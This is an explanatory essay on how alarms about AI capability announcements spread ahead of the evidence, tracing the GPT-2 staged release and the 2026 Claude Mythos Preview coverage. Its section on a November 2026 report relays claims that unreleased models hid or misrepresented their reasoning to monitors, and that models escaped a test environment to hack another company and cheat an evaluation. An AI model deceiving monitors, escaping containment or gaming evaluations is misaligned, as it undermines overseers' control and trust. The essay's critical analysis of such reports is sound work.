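# Alarm over AI capability announcements: how it spreads before the evidence, and how to judge it

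## What an alarming capability announcement is, and the GPT-2 case

A capability announcement is a developer's public statement of what a new AI model can do. Most are meant to attract customers. In a few, the developer also warns that the model could do serious harm. It then withholds the model or gives it only to chosen organisations, and releases it or a closely related model weeks or months later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that generates text. Seven years later Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in software.

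An alarm is a public claim that some capability is dangerous, whether or not the claim is right. The developer, a journalist, a rival or a professor may raise it. Alarms about new models tend to come before the evidence because, when the story breaks, the developer usually holds the only copy of the model and few outsiders can test it. Amplification often follows, meaning that the claim reaches more people or becomes stronger as people retell it, without new evidence.

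### What a developer publishes

The announcement is usually a blog post with some striking examples and test scores. Most large developers now also publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model, what it could do and what risks they found. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. A system card has far more detail than a blog post, but the same company writes both and chooses which tests to report.

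Many developers also keep a safety framework, a standing policy that they write before any particular model is ready. It sets danger thresholds, which are levels of ability (in helping someone build a biological weapon, say, or in attacking computer networks) at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-known example. A developer may declare a threshold reached because its tests showed the ability, or because the tests were inconclusive and it could not rule the ability out. The second is a precautionary classification. Both can lead to the same headline, but the first is much stronger evidence that the model has the ability.

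Release takes three main forms. In a restricted release, only chosen organisations get access, normally under contract. In a staged release, the developer publishes in steps, from smaller or safer versions up to the full model. In a general release, anyone who accepts the terms and pays any fee gets access. It also matters whether people use the model on the developer's computers or download its weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work. A company can switch off access to its own computers, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

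Little of this apparatus existed in 2019. According to The Decoder, it grew in the years after GPT-2, when the industry largely stopped withholding models and instead tested them, added safeguards and then released them.

### Hype, lies and warnings

Critics usually call an alarming announcement hype, often meaning something close to "lie". The word is more useful in a narrower sense, for a claim, hopeful or fearful, that goes beyond the available evidence.

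The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2020), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, defines hype as *inappropriate* exaggeration, the kind that defeats the purposes of communicating in a given setting. Going beyond the evidence is not enough to make a claim hype, because nearly all scientific claims do that when they generalise or predict. The five purposes she lists are accuracy, being understood, giving people what they need to make predictions, arousing interest, and building trust. These purposes conflict, so calling something hype is partly a value judgment about which ones matter in that setting and how much exaggeration they permit. A talk to schoolchildren can be more enthusiastic than a briefing to a minister who must soon make a decision.

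Intemann's main example is a 2016 *Washington Post* story whose headline described Stanford researchers as "stunned" by a stem cell experiment that helped a stroke patient walk. The trial had eighteen patients and was designed to test safety, not whether the treatment worked. The article mentioned both facts, and the lead researcher urged caution. A lay reader would still probably have come away believing that the treatment worked, which the trial could not show. Six of the patients had also suffered serious adverse effects. For Intemann, hype differs from fraud because it requires neither an intention to deceive nor a false statement.

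Intemann confines the word to exaggerated benefits. Applying it to fear stretches her account only slightly. She notes that critics have accused ethicists of exaggerating both the dangers and the promise of new technologies. A company that overstates its model's dangers has usually overstated its power too.

A claim is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. An honest warning that turns out to be wrong is neither a lie nor hype, as long as the speaker claimed no more than the evidence supported. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of flooding has done nothing wrong if the week is dry. A warning was a false alarm if the harm would not have happened even if nobody had acted on it. If people did act and the harm did not happen, the warning is much harder to classify.

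A warning can be exaggerated when it is made and still turn out to be correct. Suppose a developer announces that its model can break into any bank, based on three successful attacks on practice systems, and two years later such models do break into banks. The announcement was still hype, because it claimed more than the evidence supported at the time. Showing that a warning was exaggerated therefore does not show that the danger is unreal.

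Some overstatement comes from the vocabulary. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine terms that have a rich everyday sense and a narrow technical one. "Hallucination" suggests a mind that sees things, but in AI it covers false output from a system that predicts likely text. "Agent" suggests someone with intentions, but in practice an "agentic" system is a loop that generates text, calls other programs, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Anyone who uses such a word gets the force of the everyday sense and can retreat to the technical one when challenged. They call this "glosslighting". On their account, it requires no intent, only a foreseeable misreading and institutions that reward it, and it feeds panic as well as enthusiasm. They also claim that in either case the end goal is hype for the accumulation of capital,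 which is hard to reconcile with a theory that requires nobody to have a goal, but the mechanism does not depend on that claim. "Dangerous" can work in the same way: a developer may mean that a model makes spam cheaper to write, while readers think of something closer to explosives.

An alarm over a single model lasts weeks or months, while the better-known "hype cycle" of the consultancy Gartner tracks expectations of a whole technology over years. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, the curve begins with a trigger that draws interest, climbs to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", drops into a "Trough of Disillusionment" and may eventually reach a "Plateau of Productivity". Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, presented it as a way to help companies decide when to adopt a new technology. The main objection is that most technologies don't follow the curve.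 In 2024 The Economist extended work by the investor Michael Mullany, using Gartner's own placements of technologies over the years, and found that only about a fifth did. Many went from euphoria to panic and have not recovered. The curve is therefore weak evidence that any particular scare will deflate, or that whatever deflates will recover.

### February 2019: the announcement

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then little known outside its field, introduced GPT-2 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, GPT-2 continues it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

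OpenAI withheld that version, along with the training data and the training code. It released a technical paper, code for drawing text from the model, and a much smaller version with 124 million parameters. (OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million. They are the same models.)

OpenAI said it made this decision because it was concerned that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its post listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (fraud by deceptive message), but did not use the words "too dangerous". OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and promised to discuss the policy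 again in six months.

Most of the evidence showed what GPT-2 could do. OpenAI published hand-picked samples and reported that the model produced something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it occasionally described fires burning under water. GPT-2 also set records on several standard tests. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun in a sentence refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and human scores above 92%. The closest thing to a demonstration of misuse was a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) on Amazon reviews, which could write reviews for a chosen star rating.

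The post included no measurements of whether readers believed the text, whether they could tell it from human writing, or whether it would make a disinformation campaign any cheaper. OpenAI had decent support for its claim about capability in February, but it inferred the claim about harm from that one and was fairly candid about doing so.

### Coverage and dispute

News coverage changed the reason for the decision almost immediately. The headline of TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'* stayed close to OpenAI's wording, but the article described the model's capability as "so impressive that OpenAI has decided to release a smaller, limited version", which replaced the concern about misuse with praise for the model. In November 2019, The Verge ran the headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share*,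 and seven years later The Decoder quoted "too dangerous to release" as OpenAI's own declaration.

Researchers were arguing about GPT-2 within a day. On 15 February, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that the general reaction mixed amazement with concern. He described the response from academics in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, as "largely (but not exclusively) negative". The critics said that the model was nothing special and did not deserve the coverage, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity.

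Those charges need to be judged separately, because one is about capability and the other is about motive. The test records already counted against the strong form of the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special, although OpenAI itself described the model as a direct scale-up of an earlier one. Outsiders had no good way to check whether OpenAI was seeking publicity. Its post did end with an invitation to apply for jobs, but that proves very little, and a company can enjoy the attention that a sincere warning brings.

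Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, raised a more practical objection, quoted in The Decoder. She doubted that releasing the model in stages was much use because the work was "very easily replicable", though she allowed that it might set a precedent. OpenAI had largely conceded in February that others could copy the model, but argued that withholding it would limit who could do so at first and so allow time for discussion. The two sides disagreed over how much time this would allow and whether that time would be useful.

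Others approved of withholding the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. This was its reply to the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier but had not destroyed people's sense of what was real. It also argued that AI research could not be sustainable unless researchers weighed misuse before publishing. Some laboratories seemed to agree. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built GROVER, a similar model for generating and detecting fake news, and at first withheld its large versions. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, also decided not to release a large model of its own.

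### May 2019: the second version, and the first numbers

In May, OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters and called its policy staged release. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the smallest version but "substantially lower" than for the largest, and it thought many others could already train a comparable model. It also began sharing the two larger versions with outside partners and published a large collection of output from all four sizes, so that anyone could study text from models they could not run.

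That step produced the first figures relevant to danger, which measured how easily GPT-2's text could be detected. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, describes a test in which a simple classifier had to tell human text from GPT-2 text. It saw equal amounts of each, so guessing would be right half the time. It was right 88% of the time on the smallest model's output but only 74% on the largest's. When OpenAI restricted the models to the forty most likely words at each step, which makes their prose more predictable, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. Larger models' text was harder to detect, which gave real but modest support to the February worry, though the detector was very crude.

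### Summer 2019: replication and the six-month report

Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated it and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated its work, and Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters.

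Huyen had been right about the copying. But the fact that a model can be replicated is weak evidence about whether it is dangerous. A model that two students can rebuild may still be harmful, and it is harder to keep from people. Leahy's change of mind also suggests that OpenAI's example had some influence on people who could have ignored it.

In August OpenAI released the version with 774 million parameters and published the six-month follow-up it had promised. The follow-up contained the first evidence on whether people believed GPT-2's text. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain had shown readers news stories from GPT-2 alongside real articles from the *New York Times*. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 stories credible, compared with 83% for the *Times*. Solaiman and colleagues report a comparison by model size, in which readers found the 355-million version's stories credible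 about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75%, statistically close to the real articles.

Those numbers are less alarming once one knows how the experimenters chose the stories. They fed the model the opening of a genuine *Times* article, generated twenty continuations, and kept the three or four most readable. OpenAI defended this as a fair imitation of a propaganda office, where a person would sift the output. That may be so, but the score then measures the person and the model together. It cannot show what the model would do unattended, which was the fear about content "at scale".

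In a post releasing a model, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. It also reported that a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy to work, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s.

In OpenAI's monitoring of public forums, however, Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but nobody carrying it out, and those who discussed it showed little technical understanding. The discussion had declined by the middle of May. They attributed it to press coverage of the February announcement, which means that the alarm itself had drawn some would-be abusers to the subject. They acknowledged that monitoring forums can reveal amateurs but not intelligence services, which do not post their plans, and that OpenAI knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

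### November 2019: the full release

Kreps and McCain ran a second survey before the last step, and addressed the weakness of the first by using stories that nobody had hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories from each of three versions of the model, and a script removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated one story each. They scored it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers added the three scores and rescaled the sum to run from 1 to 10.

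| Version of GPT-2 | Hand-picked stories: share of readers finding them credible | Unpicked stories: mean credibility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | about 75% | 6.91 |

The increase from 6.72 to 6.91 was not statistically significant, though the largest model's best stories did somewhat better. Of 200 readers, 19 gave it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. The models wrote all the stories from the same sentence, the opening of a report about a seized North Korean cargo ship, so the result may not apply to other subjects. The survey also had no human-written article for comparison. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, although one objected to a claim that the United States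 and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars.

OpenAI decided to release the 1.5-billion-parameter model, writing that its small gain over the 774-million version made it "more inclined" to do so. The reasoning is sound but limited, because it compares the new model only with the previous one. It shows that the full model added little to whatever danger the August release had already created, but not how large that danger was. Any staged release has this tendency, since each version makes the next look like a small addition.

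Meanwhile, the evidence that misuse was *possible* had grown stronger. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the model produced propaganda that matched the vocabulary and positions of each ideology. The fine-tuning also made the GROVER detector much worse at recognising GPT-2's output. Adelani and colleagues had used the small public version to produce fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. OpenAI's new detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

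OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" for GPT-2. It had found no malicious code and no documented instances of misuse, though it said it could not be aware of every threat. Its other reasons for going ahead with the release were that others had released larger language models since August and that it wanted the field to have one complete example of a staged release to learn from. Solaiman and colleagues added that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway.

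Nearly all the published evidence about the two largest versions before their release came from OpenAI or from partners under contract to it. Solaiman and colleagues summarise the standard agreement, which required partners to submit manuscripts 30 days before publication and to publish only with OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse on safety grounds alone. Nothing suggests that OpenAI refused any, and its own report included Middlebury's unflattering findings. Still, for nine months, outsiders who wanted to test the full model to see whether the alarm was justified had to go through OpenAI, which had raised it.

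The GPT-2 case went through five stages: claim, withholding, coverage, dispute and release. The claim and the withholding came on the same day, and the dispute had begun by the next. It was August before OpenAI reported a survey of whether people believed the model's text.

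## Tracing a headline back to its source

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 did not contain the words "too dangerous", but a reader who saw only the later headlines could not have known that. To find out, the reader would have had to trace the claim back to the announcement and see where each part first appeared.

To trace a headline, a reader can follow the article's links and attributions back to something that cites nothing earlier, such as a company post, a leaked file or an interview. It helps to note the date of that source, and the hour if the story is moving fast, then list the retellings in order and record what each one adds to its own source. Some additions are new reporting, drawn from another person or document. Others are only new wording, which doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. It also helps to record headlines separately from the text below them, since the two often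 disagree, and to note which caveats disappear along the way. The reader can then count original sources instead of articles, since twenty articles that rest on one blog post amount to one source.

### Claude Mythos Preview: from a leaked draft to a newspaper column

The first public document in the Mythos story is *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), which Fortune published late on 26 March 2026. Nolan reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post announcing the model, in which Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and wrote that it foreshadowed a wave of models that would outpace defenders. On the record, a spokesperson was milder, calling the model "a step change" and saying that the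 company was being deliberate about its release.

The leaked document was publicity material that had come out early, complete with headings and a publication date, though a leak can make such a document look like a private confession. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) noted that two versions of the post had surfaced, identical except for the model's name, which suggests that Anthropic was still choosing a name. The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic planned to tell the public, but it is no better evidence about the model than the finished post would have been.

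The meaning first changed in Nolan's article. Anthropic had written about what a coming wave of models could do to defenders. Nolan explained this as a concern that hackers could use the model for large-scale attacks. That is a reasonable reading, but it moves the danger from future models to this one. She also reported that the draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, and that Anthropic planned to start with organisations that defend software. Later accounts seldom mentioned the expense.

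Three days later, on 29 March, the news site Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". The passages Nolan quoted from the draft included no date or likelihood, so this was new reporting if the unnamed sources were right. The same article cited one source, briefed on the coming models, for the weaker claim that a large attack *could* happen that year. Axios also called the model "a hacker's dream weapon" and compared it to an infinite warehouse of criminals who never sleep. Those phrases were only new wording, but they were probably what readers remembered.

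On 6 April, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech knows new AI models ripe for cyberattacks* (2026) retold the Axios article under a headline ending "but plans to release them anyway". Axios had written that the companies would soon release such models. Adding "anyway" made the plan sound defiant, although Fortune had already described a cautious rollout.

The next day Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to a selected group of more than 40 organisations. The newsletter Axios *AI+* (2026) carried an interview with Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Graham said the model can find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". Anthropic's written statement said it had already found thousands of severe ones. A hurried writer can easily confuse the larger number, which describes what the model might find, with the number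 Anthropic said it had already found.

The newsletter also qualified the earlier reports. It said Mythos "was widely hyped after Axios and others reported on its frightening capabilities", but Graham had said that Anthropic never formally planned to make this version generally available. Saying that a company is withholding a model suggests that it had planned to release it and then became afraid to. Three weeks later, Axios omitted this caveat. Its *Behind the Curtain* column of 29 April, under the words "Six facts. No hyperbole", listed as a fact that one of the latest models was so powerful that its maker would not release it. Anthropic did restrict the release, but the reason given was its own account of its decision.

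The version that reached the most people may have been a *New York Times* column by Thomas Friedman. One blog reposted it on 10 April as *Anthropic’s Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign* (2026), and The Nightly, an Australian news site, reprinted it as *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview* (Friedman, 2026). Friedman quoted Anthropic's statement accurately, then gave what he called his translation, that "superintelligent" AI was arriving early, "at least in this area". Anthropic had reported flaws in every major operating system and browser. Friedman inferred that anyone with the tool could hack nearly every major software system in the world, and that children might accidentally take down the power grid after school. He insisted that he was not being hyperbolic.

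Finding a flaw in an operating system is several difficult steps away from switching off a power station that uses it, and Friedman cited no evidence for those steps. His main adviser in the column was Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell had criticised other Friedman columns for relying on Mundie in the same way, and said that his claims lacked scientific evidence, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*.

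Friedman gave one argument that the announcement was "not a publicity stunt". Technologists involved had told him that leading tech companies were discussing the security implications privately with the Trump administration. This shows that the companies were telling officials the same thing as the public, which is evidence against a pure publicity stunt, but it adds no independent check on the model. The newsletter Ben's Bites then relayed his opinion column as a news item headed *Anthropic's Mythos Preview is not a publicity stunt*, and added "sources say" to the claim about private talks.

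Sceptics' claims need tracing to their sources too. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport traced Friedman's column back to Anthropic's announcement and found that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had already discovered over 500 unknown flaws. This was a useful correction for readers who thought the ability was new. But Newport attributed the phrase "terrifying warning sign" to Friedman, when it comes from the headline and does not appear in the column as The Nightly reprinted it. He also cited two rebuttals of Anthropic's findings, one from the head of Hugging Face and one from the security researcher Stanislav Fort. A reader commented that the Hugging Face chief had only been quoting Fort's experiment. If so, Newport counted one source twice, a mistake that also makes alarms look better supported than they are.

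### When a meeting becomes evidence

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. The news came out two days later. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) described an urgent summons but said that many of the executives were already in town for another meeting. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the Treasury meeting on television in calmer terms, saying that the bankers were in Washington that day and Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury" to go through the risks.

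Some retellings treated the meeting as proof of the danger. Moneywise's *Scott Bessent calls emergency meeting with bank CEOs over AI* opened with something "serious enough to pull" the bankers into a room, under a headline about AI that could crash the financial system. CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks* said explicitly that officials who call such a meeting "are communicating that the risk is systemic". Eight days after the meeting, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm memo, said the model posed risks for all companies.

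A meeting is evidence about a model only to the extent that the officials who called it know something the public does not. The Reuters report, carried by Claims Journal as *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), cited a source who said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release. Axios had also reported briefings to the Commerce Department and the government's cybersecurity agency. At least some of what officials knew therefore came from Anthropic, and the Reuters report mentions no test of the model by the Treasury or the Federal Reserve, so the meeting may not be independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

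The meeting is still modest evidence that the claim was not absurd on its face. The administration was in open dispute with Anthropic. CryptoSlate reported that on 2 March the Treasury had moved to stop using the company's products, on a presidential directive. Officials therefore had reason to distrust the company, and they had advisers who could have talked them out of believing its warning, but they took it seriously.

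The story then spread to Canada and Britain. Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed the model, among other topics, with bank executives on 10 April. Two days later, the *Financial Times* reported "urgent talks" in Britain. Mihika Sharma relayed this for Reuters in *UK regulators rush to assess risks of latest Anthropic AI model*, said that Reuters could not immediately verify the details, and mentioned the American meeting as background. The only findings about the model in her article were Anthropic's. *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal, said more specifically that Mythos would be on the agenda at the next meetings of two existing groups, within two weeks. It nevertheless said that British regulators were joining their peers abroad in "raising alarms".

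The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* described the main group as a high-level body of bank chiefs, insurers and officials, so it was not a crisis committee. The article then presented the briefing as following the "emergency meeting" in Washington. The two British accounts are compatible, because officials can talk urgently among themselves and brief the banks at a scheduled meeting later. But they give different impressions, and the agenda item is easier to check. The authorities issued their formal joint statement on AI and cyber resilience on 15 May, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026).

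By mid-April, three governments appeared to have confirmed the danger. But when Bloomberg reported on finance officials at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings in *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026), it found "far more questions than answers" about Mythos. Insurance Journal had mentioned that Wall Street banks had begun testing the model themselves. These tests are a more promising source of evidence than meetings because their results could confirm or contradict Anthropic's account.

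### The November 2026 report on unreleased models

Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Her sources were more than two dozen unnamed people "familiar with the internal debates". They told her that the models were difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors.

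The trace ends there because the article is the first document and the evidence behind it is private. With Mythos, a reader could go from the news to a draft and then to a published announcement. Mills named no test, gave no results and did not say which models had failed. She also did not say how many of her sources worked at each company, and some of the people who described the debates worked at neither.

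She did point to some public events. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Both are signs of ability and have little to do with whether anyone can control the models. The hacking of Hugging Face in July is much more relevant, because OpenAI had admitted that its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems to cheat on an evaluation. That supports the general worry about control, but outsiders cannot infer from it how the models of November behaved.

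More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, so it is hard to believe that Mills mistook one unhappy employee for a movement. The report is good evidence of a serious argument inside the companies. It is weaker evidence of how many staff held the view, since "many" could mean thirty people or a majority. Readers have only the sources' word that the models were uncontrollable, and the sources disagreed. Some thought the problem fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The one researcher Mills quoted at length predicted that *if* developers keep making models smarter until they surpass people, the models will be able to trick us.

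In the replies Mills printed, neither company confirmed or denied the central claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The lack of a denial should count for little, because although a company that thought the story baseless would have had good reason to say so, firms often avoid arguing with anonymous employees.

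Mills also cited people who had spoken under their own names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Both statements are about the pace of the whole field, so they make the employees' fears more plausible but don't confirm what happened in any particular test.

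The claim had become stronger before anyone else repeated it. The Axios article's search title said that employees feared the models were "too unsafe to release". The headline on the page said "too powerful to ever release", and "ever" adds a lot, because some participants in the debate expected a fix. About five hours later, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, although Axios's headings had "too unsafe" and "too powerful". The next day, the title of Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) combined the two Axios versions.

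The headline of Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* attributed the demand to "OpenAI and Anthropic employees", while its text correctly attributed it to some of them. Retelling can also soften a claim. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* described employees as "questioning whether" the technology was too powerful to deploy, which is weaker than what Mills wrote.

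The tone of a retelling is a poor guide to its accuracy. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) dismissed the whole story as fear-mongering, but it gave more detail about the July hack than Mills did. It reported that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, whereas Mills mentioned only unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* was more sober, but it said that "the supplied material does not provide a date" for the hack. Its writer had evidently worked from a summary without looking up the hack, which other outlets had covered for months.

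Politicians reacted within a day or so. According to IBTimes UK, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii considered the alarm nearly universal. That is a much broader claim than two dozen unnamed sources can support, though he may have had other warnings in mind. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Hearing from them would improve the evidence far more than further articles would, because named witnesses could say which tests they meant and others could question them. IBTimes UK also noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price before trading opened that day. It did not claim that the report was the cause, and the timing alone does not show that it was.

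### Why claims grow in the retelling

Much of the strength of a news story's claims comes from the material journalists receive. In a 2014 BMJ study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues linked exaggeration in health news to exaggeration in universities' press releases. This kind of study cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but it does make the press release an obvious place to look. With Mythos, the boldest comparison, "far ahead of any other AI model", was in Anthropic's draft before any journalist saw it.

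AI reporting is especially vulnerable to this because companies supply so much of its material. Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* summarized the research as showing that coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and often takes their claims at face value. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the media researcher Felix Simon makes the same complaint, and the journalism professor Marisa Porto adds that newsrooms rarely check later whether a product worked, because by then another has appeared. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* describes journalists rushing to cover whatever fills their social media feeds. These are experienced observers' judgments, not measurements, but they fit the Mythos story, in which most outlets had only Anthropic's statements to report.

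The original source may also be hard to access. The blogger thinkingaides, in *Threat Inflation*, found the Fortune article behind a paywall and had to piece the story together from other accounts. Many other readers must have seen only retellings too.

The AI risks that news organisations emphasise also vary. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage of AI risks in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers began with 921,057 links to English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Filtering by a list of news sites left 178,172, of which they could download 31,252. GPT-4o, a language model, identified 20,935 articles that described some effect of AI. The researchers then used a language model to sort the negative effects into the categories of a standard catalogue of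 AI risks.

Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common category overall, though Israeli and Indian outlets gave them noticeably less space. In the United States, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets both used politicised language. The left-leaning ones put these same harms first, while the right-leaning ones gave most attention to malicious actors and misuse, the category that includes stories about AI hackers. Right-leaning outlets might therefore be more receptive to an alarm like the one over Mythos than to one about, for example, electricity use.

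That expectation is only an extrapolation, because the articles all predate Mythos and the sample leaves out most paywalled pages. The study also measures which risks outlets mention, not how accurately they describe them. Earlier findings on political differences between outlets are mixed. Allaham and colleagues cite 2018 work by Brennen that found right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and security while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, but they also cite a later study of ChatGPT headlines that found no strong polarisation.

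In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues called the broader process the social amplification of risk. On their account, the people and institutions that pass on news of a hazard can strengthen or weaken the public's sense of it, and the public's response then causes further effects far from the original hazard. The Mythos leak had such effects almost at once. Thinkingaides quotes CNBC as reporting that a fund of cybersecurity shares lost 4.5% on the news and that the security firm Tenable fell 9%, when only Anthropic and a few early customers had the model.

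The framework is good at describing how a fear spreads, but it cannot show whether the fear is exaggerated. Judging that requires knowing how large the risk was to begin with, and in April nobody outside a small circle could know that. Retelling might even have brought an understated danger closer to its true size. Tracing a headline has the same limit, since it can show that "superintelligent" entered the Mythos story with Friedman, but not that he was wrong.

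Critics spread alarming claims too. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and condemns the company because of them. Several reactions to the November report fit the description. IBTimes UK quotes the activist Melanie D'Arrigo calling on the companies to "pull the plug", and another commentator asking why they should keep their funding. Both reactions assume that the models are as dangerous as the unnamed sources believed. They may be sensible if the sources were right, so calling them criti-hype is only a reason to check that assumption.

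Debunkers also exaggerate claims to make them easier to refute. The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (July 2026) said that Anthropic had announced a model "so omnipotent" that it was too dangerous to release. Anthropic had claimed that its model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and showing that the model isn't omnipotent doesn't refute that claim.

### Who gains from an alarm

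A developer that warns about its own model also advertises it. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way to signal "most powerful". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against credulous AI hype*, suspected Anthropic of publishing claims without a model to excite investors before going public. The suspicion has spread across political lines. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* noted that many of the industry's fiercest critics would agree with David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that fear-mongering helps the companies by making them look valuable and powerful.

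The leaked files lend this some support. Alongside the draft post, Nolan found plans for a retreat at an English manor where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude capabilities, as part of a drive to win large customers. Exclusivity evidently helped sell the product. But a company that restricts a model gives up most of its potential paying customers, and Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits to the organisations testing Mythos. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, since they pay for its own service, and they may win it customers. Even so, they would be an expensive way to promote a claim the company knew to be false.

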